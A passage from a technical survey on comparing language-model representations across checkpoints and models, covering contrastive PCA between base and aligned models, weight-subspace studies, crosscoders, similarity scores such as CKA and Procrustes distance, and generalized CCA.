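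These numbers come from axes fitted to the first two checkpoints only. Fitting all three together by maximum likelihood rotates axes 2 and 3 by about 8 degrees, and the correlations become −0.09, −0.15 and 0.26. The change at checkpoint 3 then appears to be spread over the whole run. Fitting the axes to the earlier checkpoints and applying them to the later ones better shows when an axis stops being common.

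The choice of layer also matters. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, replaced small groups of layers in fine-tuned models with the original layers and measured the resulting loss. For versions of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the loss was highest for layers whose activations had differed most from their neighbours' before fine-tuning. The rank correlation between similarity to the neighbours and loss was between −0.83 and −0.88 on five datasets. For the base model, LLaMA-2-7B, it was only between −0.31 and 0.15. A chat model's activations may therefore indicate which layers to examine in its fine-tuned versions, but this method seems unreliable for a base model.

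Liu and colleagues also found that the largest eigenvalues were nearly identical, which made single eigenvectors hard to trace from one layer to the next. They therefore compared the subspaces spanned by the leading components. The same precaution makes sense for checkpoints when two axes have similar variances.

The closest published work, *Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks* (2021), covers parts of this procedure. It tracks image networks through training by measuring the angle between the principal subspace after each epoch and that of a fully trained network. This shows when a subspace settles, but not how the variance along shared axes changes.

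Wang and colleagues used multi-context PCA to do the second kind of analysis on lung cancer, treating each patient as a group and each tumour cell as a row. Patients with later-stage cancer had higher loadings on one of the five axes, but the cells' average position along that axis did not differ significantly between stages I and IV. With checkpoints in place of patients, the same analysis could show a change during training that does not appear in the average activations.

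### When the coordinates stop being comparable

Checkpoints of one run always formally share coordinates, but a unit's role can change so much over a long run that comparing the unit across checkpoints means little. Separate runs can also diverge from the same starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examined three released versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, that were supposed to have different starting weights but actually had the same starting weights and data order as the original. Yet after 143,000 steps, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained on the data in a different order.

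The evidence that the models shared starting weights came from weight rows reserved for padding. Training had only shrunk these rows, so each final row had almost exactly the same direction as at step 1, with a cosine above 0.999999997. Researchers can use such rows to check whether models have a common origin, but a common origin does not guarantee that their units still correspond.

We can test the correspondence directly by running the same prompts through two checkpoints and correlating every unit in one with every unit in the other. If most units correlate best with the same unit in the other checkpoint, comparing covariance matrices is reasonable. For a residual stream, where single units may mean little, we can use Procrustes alignment instead. If rotating one checkpoint's activations brings them much closer to the other's, the coordinates have drifted, and it is safer to compare Gram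 matrices.

The effect of fine-tuning depends on the method. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained one model on the same data with six different losses. Supervised fine-tuning and two variants that filter or reweight the examples changed the weights in almost the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.97. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, changed them in an orthogonal subspace. There was also a loss barrier, meaning that the loss rises on the straight path between two sets of weights, and CKA collapsed. Since CKA ignores rotations, the model must have changed which inputs it represents as similar, and not only rotated its coordinates.

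The base model may matter too. Gueta, Venezian and colleagues, in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Fine-tuned Language Models*, found that well-performing fine-tuned models occupy well-defined regions of weight space. But according to the LessWrong post *speculative inferences about path dependence in llm*, loss barriers often separate versions of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same task, though not versions of RoBERTa, which was pretrained for much longer on more data. A loss barrier is a good reason to check whether hidden units have exchanged roles, although it doesn't prove that they have.

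### Contrastive PCA between a base model and an aligned model

CPCA treats all the checkpoints alike. Contrastive PCA, which Abid and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead looks for directions in which one dataset varies much more than another. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, used it to compare aligned language models, which developers have trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, with their base models. If Σ₁ is the aligned model's covariance matrix at some layer and Σ₀ the base model's, the method finds the direction v of length one that maximises

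v′(Σ₁ − αΣ₀)v.

The number α sets how heavily variance in the base model counts against a direction. With α = 0, the method is ordinary PCA of the aligned model. If the two models have common axes, so that Σ₁ = BL₁B′ and Σ₀ = BL₀B′, the matrix in brackets is B(L₁ − αL₀)B′. Contrastive PCA then returns the common axes, and α affects only their order. Here is an example with three common axes:

| Axis | Base variance | Aligned variance | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 1 | Score, α = 100 |
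|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | **12** | 2 | −988 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | **3** | −96 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | **−0.99** |

With α = 1, the method selects axis 2, where the variance increased most. With α = 100, it selects axis 3, where both models have low variance and nothing changed. A direction has a positive score at α = 100 only if the aligned model's variance along it is more than 100 times the base model's.

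Lee and colleagues used α = 100. They chose it from eight values between 1 and 1,000 by how accurately a linear classifier could tell harmful requests from benign instructions on held-out data. This criterion favours directions that separate the two kinds of prompt, whether or not alignment increased the variance along them.

The number of prompts also matters. The study used 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts, with one row of activations for each, and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 hidden dimensions per layer. The base model's covariance matrix therefore has rank at most 999, which leaves over 3,000 dimensions with no sample variance. Unless researchers first reduce the number of dimensions, a large α pushes the search towards these dimensions, even though the base model might well vary along them on other prompts.

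The separation between harmful and benign prompts holds up on new data. Lee and colleagues fitted directions to half of the prompts and measured Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, on the other half. Cohen's d ranged from 2.71 to 3.23 for their four main models, and the lowest value among fourteen models was 1.69. If the groups are the same size and d is 3, the difference between them accounts for about 69 per cent of the variance along the direction. A covariance matrix computed from such a mixture therefore largely reflects the choice of prompts. The measurement uses the aligned model's activations, so it can't show whether the base model already separated the two groups.

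Token position affected the result even more. In five models, the highest d at any layer was between 2.78 and 7.35 at the final token, but only between 0.20 and 0.26 at the first. This is expected, because a model has processed almost none of the prompt at the first token.

Arditi and colleagues had earlier identified a direction associated with refusal, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In five of eight models, this direction lay within 20 degrees of the subspace spanned by the five leading contrastive axes, whereas a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically be about 88 degrees away. In Starling-LM-7B-alpha the angle was 77 degrees, even though the contrastive axes separated its prompts well. Some overlap is expected, because a difference between the averages of two groups adds variance in that direction. Contrastive PCA seems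 useful for finding candidate directions, but it doesn't test whether the base and aligned models have common axes.

### The Universal Weight Subspace study

The largest search for shared directions among related models uses their weights rather than their activations. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 vision transformers, 50 versions of LLaMA-3-8B, 177 versions of GPT-2 and 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tunes a model whose original weights stay fixed. They hypothesise that networks with the same architecture converge on the same low-dimensional subspace of weights at each layer, largely regardless of their starting weights or training data.

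For each layer, the algorithm stacks the corresponding weight matrices of all the models, subtracts an average, and applies a singular value decomposition. It keeps the leading directions that together explain a chosen share of the variance, then projects each model's weights onto them. Kaushik and colleagues note that when the algorithm decomposes only one side of the matrices, this is PCA on the pooled rows or columns of all the models. The method is therefore pooled PCA, not CPCA. It finds directions that describe the whole collection well, but doesn't test whether the models have the same principal axes.

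To check the subspaces, the researchers replaced models' weights with their projections and measured performance:

| Models | Original | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers from the collection, accuracy | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Five vision transformers outside the collection, accuracy | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| Nine ResNet-50 image networks trained from scratch, accuracy | 81.0% | 77.9% |
| Mistral adapters for nine new tasks, subspace from 50 adapters, ROUGE-L | 73.7 | 55.8 |
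| The same, subspace from 450 adapters, ROUGE-L | 73.7 | 72.3 |

The vision transformers needed only 16 dimensions, and most of the variance among the Mistral adapters lay in 16 or fewer directions per layer. But the adapter results suggest that the subspace is less universal than its name implies. Fifty adapters were not enough to identify it, since using 450 raised the score on new tasks by more than 16 points on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely generated text matches a reference answer.

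Kaushik and colleagues state that their theory is conditional and "does not prove universality for the networks we study". Their main theorem shows that the error in estimating a shared subspace shrinks as the number of tasks grows, but not that a low-dimensional subspace exists. The theorem also concerns the functions that models compute, and it applies to their weights only if all the models start from the same reference weights and stay close enough to them for a linear approximation to hold. Several of the collections do not meet this condition because their models were trained from scratch.

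Most of the published criticism is informal and concerns shared starting weights. In the Hacker News thread *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (lukeplato, 2025), the commenter modeless objected that the 500 vision transformers are fine-tuned versions of one base model. If so, the subspace would be universal only among models derived from that base, and their similarity would be unsurprising. The paper, however, describes the vision transformers as having different initializations. *Position* (2026), a paper on generating neural-network weights with AI, views the result more favourably but calls it "still preliminary".

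The algebra supports the objection when the algorithm decomposes only one side of the matrices. The weights of fine-tuned model m are W₀ + Eₘ, where W₀ is the base model's weight matrix and Eₘ is a small change. In the one-sided case, the average that the algorithm subtracts has just one value per row or column, so most of W₀ remains. The leading shared directions are then close to those of W₀, even if the changes Eₘ have nothing in common. Decomposing both sides avoids this problem because the algorithm then subtracts the models' entire average weight matrix. Comparing the adapters also avoids it because they contain only the changes.

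The ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch provide better evidence that models can share a subspace without common starting weights. But these networks are convolutional, and their filters cover small patches of an image, which may limit the useful patterns they can learn. Transformers don't have this constraint. Pooled PCA of the raw weights could also completely miss a similarity between two separately trained transformers if their units are in a different order.

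Fine-tuned models can also share directions in their weight changes without having common axes in their activations. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, adding Eₘ to that matrix changes the output by xEₘ. When the models' weight changes lie in a common output subspace, their activations therefore change within that subspace, at least in the first layer where the models differ. The covariance matrices of those activations can still have different axes, because the axes also depend on the inputs and on what the layer computed before fine-tuning.

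### Crosscoders and common axes

Researchers who compare a base model with its fine-tuned version often use a crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. It is a small network that learns one dictionary of features for both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe how it approximates the activations for an input x:

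base activation ≈ sumⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ + constant

chat activation ≈ sumⱼ fⱼ(x) eⱼ + constant

The number fⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j on this input and is the same for both models. The vectors dⱼ and eⱼ are the feature's directions in the base and chat models, and their lengths can differ. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most strengths at zero on any input. If dⱼ shrinks to zero while eⱼ stays long, the usual interpretation is that the feature exists only in the chat model.

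Common principal axes are at right angles, so there can't be more of them than hidden units. Crosscoder features can overlap, and there are usually many more of them. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with another model using 131,072 features, which is 32 for each of Llama's hidden units.

This makes crosscoders better at finding rare features. Suppose a feature has strength 10 on one token in 10,000 and zero on the rest. Its variance is about 0.01, so it would hardly affect a common axis with a variance of 8, but a crosscoder could still give it a separate entry. In Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found features for refusing harmful instructions and for noticing false statements by the user.

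Common axes are easier to reproduce than crosscoder features. For one set of covariance matrices, the estimated axes depend little on the starting point if the variances are well separated. Features can vary much more between training runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, the single-model equivalent of crosscoders, from different random starts. Unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but the subspaces they spanned did. A crosscoder also needs both models' activations for the same text, while CPCA does not.

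### Features wrongly assigned to one model

A crosscoder can make a feature look new when the base model already had it. Minder and colleagues traced this problem to the L1 penalty in the original training objective, which adds

fⱼ(x) (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖eⱼ‖)

for each feature, where ‖dⱼ‖ is the length of dⱼ. They identified two ways in which it can mislead.

The first, complete shrinkage, affects features that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature has a true length of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the objective for each length d is (true length − d)² + 0.8d. The value of d that minimizes this is the true length minus 0.4, which gives 0.6 in the chat model and zero in the base model. The feature then appears exclusive to the chat model.

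The second, latent decoupling, occurs because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. A shared feature with length 1 in both models adds 2 to the penalty when its strength is 1. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are active on the same inputs, each with length 1 and strength 1, also add 2 in total. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

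A check for both errors calculates how much of each supposedly chat-only feature best explains the base model's activations, then divides that by the amount for the chat model. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model. Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder labelled chat-only in Gemma 2 2B failed this check. A crosscoder version called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch instead of penalising length, largely avoided the problem.

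They also tested which features mattered to the chat model's behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and passing the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first nine tokens analysed in each response, the half of the BatchTopK features rated most chat-specific closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6 per cent for the other half. With the original crosscoder, ranking features by length didn't identify the important ones.

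The number of exclusive features depends on the training objective in other ways too. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues in which penalising the two lengths separately encouraged exclusive features, while penalising their joint length produced none. The joint penalty favours sharing regardless of the activations, because a shared feature of length 1 in each model adds √2 (about 1.41) to the penalty, while two separate features of length 1 add 2.

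Jiralerspong and Bricken address the bias towards shared features by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. On simulated data with known features, this recovered more of the features that were truly exclusive to one model, but it generally also produced more false positives. They consider the extra false positives acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a real difference is worse than investigating a false one.

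Crosscoders can also make the opposite error, treating different directions as one shared feature. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Many features counted as shared because their vectors in the two models had similar lengths, even though those vectors were almost at right angles. Such an angle would suggest a real change between a base model and its fine-tuned version, but between models without shared coordinates it may mean only that their hidden units don't correspond.

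Even a correctly labelled chat-only feature may not be a new concept. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned during fine-tuning from an existing one that now responds to different inputs.

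## Scoring the similarity of two models with different coordinates

When two models have different coordinates, most studies compare their Gram matrices using a single score. These scores are the closest counterpart to the classical tests of whether covariance matrices are equal or proportional, but they measure a degree of similarity and have no associated chi-square distribution.

### CKA as a measure of proportionality

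The most common score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If G₁ = XX′ and G₂ = YY′ are the two models' centred Gram matrices, then

CKA = tr(G₁G₂) / √( tr(G₁²) tr(G₂²) ).

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products. CKA is therefore the cosine between the matrices when each is written as one long list of numbers. *SOTAlign* (2026) gives a short proof of this. Kornblith and colleagues point out that linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier described in 1976.

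*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses CKA to compare eleven sites of differing widths within every layer of a transformer. The numerator of CKA equals the sum of the squared entries of Y′X, which has one row per unit of one model and one column per unit of the other. This avoids computing the Gram matrices, which would each have ten billion entries for 100,000 tokens.

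CKA is 1 exactly when one Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other. This condition is proportionality, the second level of the Flury hierarchy, applied to inputs instead of hidden units. The two sets of activations then differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. If the models share coordinates, a rotation may be a real change that CKA can't detect. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which compares one model's activations on the same query under different system prompts, therefore supplements CKA with other measures, including the cosine between the activations themselves.

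A low CKA doesn't rule out common axes. The toy layer and the three-unit model from earlier have exactly the same two axes among the inputs, with eigenvalues 32 and 8 in one model and 4 and 32 in the other. Their CKA is

(32 × 4 + 8 × 32) / √( (32² + 8²)(4² + 32²) ) = 384/1,064 = 0.36.

A high CKA doesn't establish that two models share axes either. The earlier matrices [5.1 0; 0 4.9] and [5 0.1; 0.1 5] have axes 45 degrees apart, but if they were two models' Gram matrices within one plane of input patterns, their CKA would be 0.9996.

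### Why Flury's chi-square does not carry over

Flury's chi-square can't test whether two Gram matrices are proportional, because both come from the same inputs and so aren't independent samples. An unusual input changes the same row and column in both.

Drawing new inputs for one of the models doesn't help, because the entries of its Gram matrix would then refer to different texts from the other model's. Treating a Gram matrix as a sample covariance matrix would mean counting the inputs as variables and the hidden units as independent observations, but the units were trained together. The likelihood-ratio statistic is also undefined, because every row of a centred Gram matrix sums to zero, which makes the determinant zero.

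Researchers can instead shuffle the inputs of one model and recalculate the score many times. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* computes the p-value as

(1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

This reverses the roles of the hypotheses in Flury's tests. The null hypothesis is now that the models' responses are unrelated, so a small p-value shows only that the models have something in common, which may be just that both can tell code from prose.

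### How the scores weight the axes

Let uᵢ and λᵢ be the axes and eigenvalues of the first Gram matrix, and wⱼ and μⱼ those of the second. Substituting them into the definition gives

CKA = sumᵢ sumⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ′wⱼ)² / √( sumᵢ λᵢ² · sumⱼ μⱼ² ).

The term (uᵢ′wⱼ)² is the overlap between the axes uᵢ and wⱼ. It is 1 if the axes coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. CKA weights each overlap by the product of the variances along the two axes.

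The main alternative is canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It looks for one linear readout from each model such that the two outputs correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs, then for a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the models have p₁ and p₂ axes, with p₁ the smaller number, the mean squared canonical correlation is

sumᵢ sumⱼ (uᵢ′wⱼ)² / p₁.

This score uses the same overlaps as before but leaves out the variances. For models with equal numbers of axes, it is CKA after whitening. It is also Krzanowski's sum of squared cosines, applied to input patterns and divided by its maximum.

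The difference can be very large. Suppose that two models share one axis with a variance of 10, and that each has nine further axes with a variance of 1, none of which overlaps with any axis of the other model. Then

CKA = (10 × 10) / (10² + 9 × 1²) = 100/109 = 0.92,

while the mean squared canonical correlation is 1/10 = 0.10. Almost half of each model's variance, 9 parts out of 19, is unrelated to the other model, and CKA is still above 0.9.

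Several other scores lie between these two. The Procrustes distance d measures how far apart two models' activations remain after Procrustes alignment:

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 × (sum of the singular values of X′Y),

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X. If both activation matrices are first scaled to length one, d² = 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine between them after alignment. A shared axis adds to c in proportion to its variance, not the square of its variance, so in the example c is 10/19, or 0.53.

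Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) averages the canonical correlations, giving more weight to patterns that account for more of one model's activations. The weights use absolute values, so PWCCA, unlike the other scores, can change when we rotate the hidden units. If each unit and each readout lies along one principal axis, each weight is the square root of the variance along the corresponding axis.

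The table also includes the opposite case, in which the models share the nine small axes but not the large one:

| Score | Weight of a shared axis with variance λ | Only the large axis shared | Only the nine small axes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | λ² | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Procrustes cosine | λ | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| PWCCA, units along the axes | √λ | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

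Where singular vector CCA (SVCCA) falls in this table depends on a chosen variance threshold. SVCCA keeps enough principal components of each model to explain that share of the variance and weights them all equally. In the first case, it keeps all ten axes and gives 0.10 with a threshold of 99 per cent, but keeps only the large axis and gives 1 with a threshold of 50 per cent.

None of these scores corresponds to the middle level of the Flury hierarchy, where the axes are common but the variances are free. CKA and the Procrustes cosine reach 1 only if the Gram matrices are proportional. The mean squared canonical correlation ignores the variances and is 1 for the toy layer and the three-unit model, but it is also 1 for any two models whose patterns span the same subspace, whatever their axes within it.

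### Evidence on what the scores miss

The emphasis on large axes helps in practice. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks of the same design from different random starts. For each layer in one network, they checked whether the layer with the highest similarity score in another network was the corresponding one. It was 99.3 per cent of the time with CKA, compared with 10.6 per cent with the mean squared canonical correlation, 11.1 per cent with PWCCA and at most 15.1 per cent with SVCCA. CKA didn't have this large lead on transformers, where every score did better than chance and the mean squared canonical correlation was among the best.

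The disadvantage is that CKA can stay high while a model loses information. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took the 768-unit last layer of BERT base and deleted its principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. They counted the change as detectable once the CKA score between the reduced and original layers fell below the score between networks trained from different random starts. They also trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components. Its accuracy was 80 per cent with all the components, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

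| Score | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The order is the same as in the previous table. By the time CKA passed the threshold, only about 23 of the 768 components were left, and the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

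PWCCA failed a different test because it rated layer 7 of one BERT network as further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. The random initialization therefore affected the score more than even large differences in depth did. The Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only if they were at least four or five apart, and CKA did somewhat better. Ding and colleagues found that the Procrustes distance performed consistently well across a larger set of benchmarks. It seems a sensible second score to report alongside CKA, though on one of their benchmarks no score was significantly better than chance at predicting how networks differ on unfamiliar data.

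The algebra of a single disturbed component explains much of this. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, replaced one principal component of a dataset with random noise of the same variance and compared the result with the original. If λₖ is the variance of that component, then approximately

CKA = 1 − λₖ² / sumᵢ λᵢ²

Procrustes cosine = 1 − λₖ / sumᵢ λᵢ.

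In the ten-axis example, replacing one small axis lowers CKA to 0.99 and the Procrustes cosine to 0.95. The formulas closely matched the scores on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains.

In a second experiment, Cloos and colleagues started from random numbers and adjusted them to raise their similarity to a brain recording. In one dataset, CKA came close to 1 before the artificial data contained as much information about the monkey's task as the recording did. The score at which most of the task information appeared also varied between datasets. For a version of the Procrustes score that runs from 0 to 1, it was about 0.5 in one dataset and 0.8 in another. So there is no general threshold above which two models count as similar. The researchers also adjusted artificial data towards two target scores at once and found, for one dataset, that a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high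 CKA, but not the reverse.

Language models can come close to the extreme case. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B before using the larger model to train the smaller one. The models' middle layers had a CKA of 0.99, but a few hidden dimensions with extremely large activations dominated the score. Even with those dimensions removed, the best match for the last layer was only 0.38. The models also scored very differently on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, at 24.5 and 82.9. This gap is a weaker reason to doubt the CKA score, because the models could have similar middle layers and differ later on.

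Two models can have a CKA of 0.99 and still differ greatly. Suppose one axis holds half of each model's variance and 100 others divide the rest equally. If the models share only the large axis, their CKA is 0.99 but their Procrustes cosine is 0.5. CKA is also the cosine of the angle between the models' Gram matrices, and cosines change slowly near 1, so a CKA of 0.99 still leaves an angle of 8 degrees. Some researchers now remove the highest-variance dimensions before computing CKA. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), for example, removes the top five.

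### Too few inputs or too few units

When hidden units outnumber inputs, CKA can be high for models that have nothing in common. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two unrelated matrices of random numbers. If both have p columns and n rows, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1).

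With 4,096 units, the expected score is 0.80 for 1,000 inputs and 0.04 for 100,000 independent inputs. The high score comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which holds each input's dot product with itself. These entries are large and positive in every model, and in a wide random model the other entries are small by comparison, so both Gram matrices are close to multiples of the same matrix.

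Real activations have a few dominant axes, so the bias is usually smaller than for random numbers. We can calculate it exactly for any pair of models. Averaging a centred Gram matrix over every possible order of the inputs makes all its diagonal entries equal, and all its other entries equal too. It follows that the average CKA over all shuffles is

√(γ₁γ₂) / (n − 1), where γ = (sumᵢ λᵢ)² / sumᵢ λᵢ².

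γ is a model's effective dimension. It is 10 for a model with ten axes of equal variance, but only 3.3 for the model with one variance of 10 and nine of 1. For the toy layer and the three-unit model, with five inputs, the average CKA over shuffles is 0.34. Their actual CKA of 0.36 is therefore barely above chance, even though they share both axes.

The usual correction leaves out the diagonal entries and adjusts the centring to match. The resulting score, debiased CKA, can be slightly negative. Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with the brain activity of people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA was high even when random numbers replaced the brain data, and shuffling the pictures hardly changed it. Debiased CKA was about zero in both cases. With the pictures in the right order, it showed a small similarity to brain scans and none to magnetic recordings.

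Taking the highest of many scores creates a further bias. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest score will be well above the average even if the models are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for this by applying each shuffle to all the layers at once and recording the highest score each time. If only 5 per cent of these maxima exceed τ, the calibrated score is (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

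The correction weakened some of the evidence that models converge as they improve. The study compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for the Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a score that only checks whether two models agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours. Much of the apparent convergence in overall geometry therefore came from larger models having more units and more layers. According to the study, the guarantee requires interchangeable inputs, which again means shuffling whole texts and not single tokens.

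Recording only some of a model's units has the opposite effect. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the version of CKA corrected for the number of inputs then underestimates the similarity, by a factor of about

1 / √( (1 + (γ₁ − 1)/q₁) (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/q₂) ),

where q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of recorded units. Two identical representations with an effective dimension of 100 would score only about 0.50 if we recorded a random 100 units from each. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, trace the loss to the axes. With few units, the smaller axes among the inputs mix with one another and no longer line up with the true ones, which lowers both CKA and the CCA scores. Kang and colleagues can partly undo this, but only for the leading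 axes.

Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that corrects for both inputs and units. Some bias remains, and Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator of CKA or of the squared Procrustes distance can remove it entirely. They propose instead the average squared difference between matching entries of the two Gram matrices, after dividing each matrix by its number of units. This distance has an unbiased estimator. The distance is zero only when the rescaled matrices are equal, so it corresponds to the top level of the Flury hierarchy, while CKA corresponds to the second. But the distance also treats a difference in scale alone as a difference between the models.

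However complex the inputs are, the error of this estimate depends on 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂, where M is the number of inputs and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of units recorded from the two models. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend recording about as many inputs as units. Their advice matters most for brain recordings, or when researchers store only a few hundred randomly chosen units to save memory. Recording a whole layer removes the sampling error from the units, and more inputs always reduce the remaining error.

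### What a single score leaves out

Even an unbiased score doesn't show which axes two models share. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which uses CKA to compare small language models trained from different random starts, acknowledges that a global score can't show which features the models share. A CKA of 0.5 might mean that the models share half their axes exactly or that all their axes overlap partially.

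For two models, we can recover some of this information by multiplying the second Gram matrix by each axis of the first, as Kornblith and colleagues do. If u is a common axis, G₂u points in the same direction as u, and its length is the second model's eigenvalue. In the example with a CKA of 0.92, the multiplication makes the shared axis ten times as long and reduces the other nine to zero. For the toy layer and the three-unit model, whose CKA is only 0.36, both axes keep their direction. This check is much closer to CPCA than any of the scores are, but it depends on the first model's axes, which may be unstable.

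With three or more models, even a complete table of pairwise scores may not reveal whether all the models share an axis. Suppose that each of three models has two axes of equal variance. In one case, all three share one axis and each has another of its own. In the other case, each pair shares a different axis, so no axis is common to all three. In both cases, every pair has a CKA of 0.5 and a mean squared canonical correlation of 0.5.

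## Estimating one shared space for many models

Analyzing all the models together can distinguish the two cases that give identical pairwise scores. Let Pᵢ be the projection matrix of model i, an inputs-by-inputs matrix that keeps the part of a pattern that a linear readout of the model can reproduce and removes the rest. If the three models share one axis and each also has one of its own, the sum P₁ + P₂ + P₃ has eigenvalues 3, 1, 1 and 1. If each pair shares a different axis, the eigenvalues are 2, 2 and 2.

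A joint analysis also needs only one map per model. For 44 models, that means 44 maps into a common space instead of 1,892 maps between ordered pairs. Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, point out that separate pairwise maps can also contradict each other, because mapping model A to model C through model B may give a different result from mapping A to C directly.

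### Generalized CCA

The sum of projection matrices is the basis of MAX-VAR, a widely used form of generalized CCA (GCCA). Let X₁ to Xₖ be the centred activation matrices of k models on the same n inputs. GCCA looks for r patterns over the inputs, the columns of a matrix G, and for a matrix Wᵢ of readout weights for each model. It minimises

sumᵢ ‖G − XᵢWᵢ‖², where G′G is the identity matrix.

For any given G, ordinary regression finds the best Wᵢ, and the fitted patterns are PᵢG. The total error is then

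kr − tr( G′(P₁ + … + Pₖ)G ),

so the best G consists of the r leading eigenvectors of the sum. According to *Revisiting Deep Generalized Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023), MAX-VAR owes much of its popularity to this direct solution.

The eigenvalue for a pattern g is the sum over the models of g′Pᵢg, the share of g's variance that model i's activations explain. This share is the R² from regressing g on those activations. With five models, an eigenvalue of 4.5 means that the models explain 90 per cent of the pattern's variance on average, and an eigenvalue of 5 means that all of them reproduce the pattern exactly. With two models, the leading eigenvalues are one plus the canonical correlations.

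In practice, the calculation has four steps:

1. Centre each model's activations and keep the leading q principal components.
2. Rescale the retained patterns over inputs to length one. They form the columns of Uᵢ, and Pᵢ = UᵢUᵢ′.
3. Put U₁ to Uₖ side by side and apply a singular value decomposition. The left singular vectors are the eigenvectors of the sum, and the squared singular values are its eigenvalues.
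4. Keep the leading r vectors as G, then regress G on each model's activations to get Wᵢ.

*Generalized Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Sørensen, Kanatsoulis and Sidiropoulos, 2020) shows that GCCA amounts to finding where subspaces intersect. Each model's activations span a subspace of patterns over the inputs, and GCCA searches for the patterns that lie in all of these subspaces. Anchor PCA, described earlier, also adds projection matrices, but its subspaces consist of directions over the variables that the groups share.

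### Why the rank must be cut first

Without the first step, GCCA is subject to the limit that Kornblith and colleagues proved for every measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps. With too few inputs, it can show perfect agreement between models that have nothing in common. For example, if five models process 200 inputs, each model's centred activation matrix can have a rank of at most 199. The patterns across the inputs whose values add up to zero also form a space of 199 dimensions, so if every matrix has rank 199, every model can reproduce all of these patterns. Each projection matrix is then the identity on that space, their sum is five times the identity, and all 199 eigenvalues there are 5, as they would be for five tables of random numbers of the same size.

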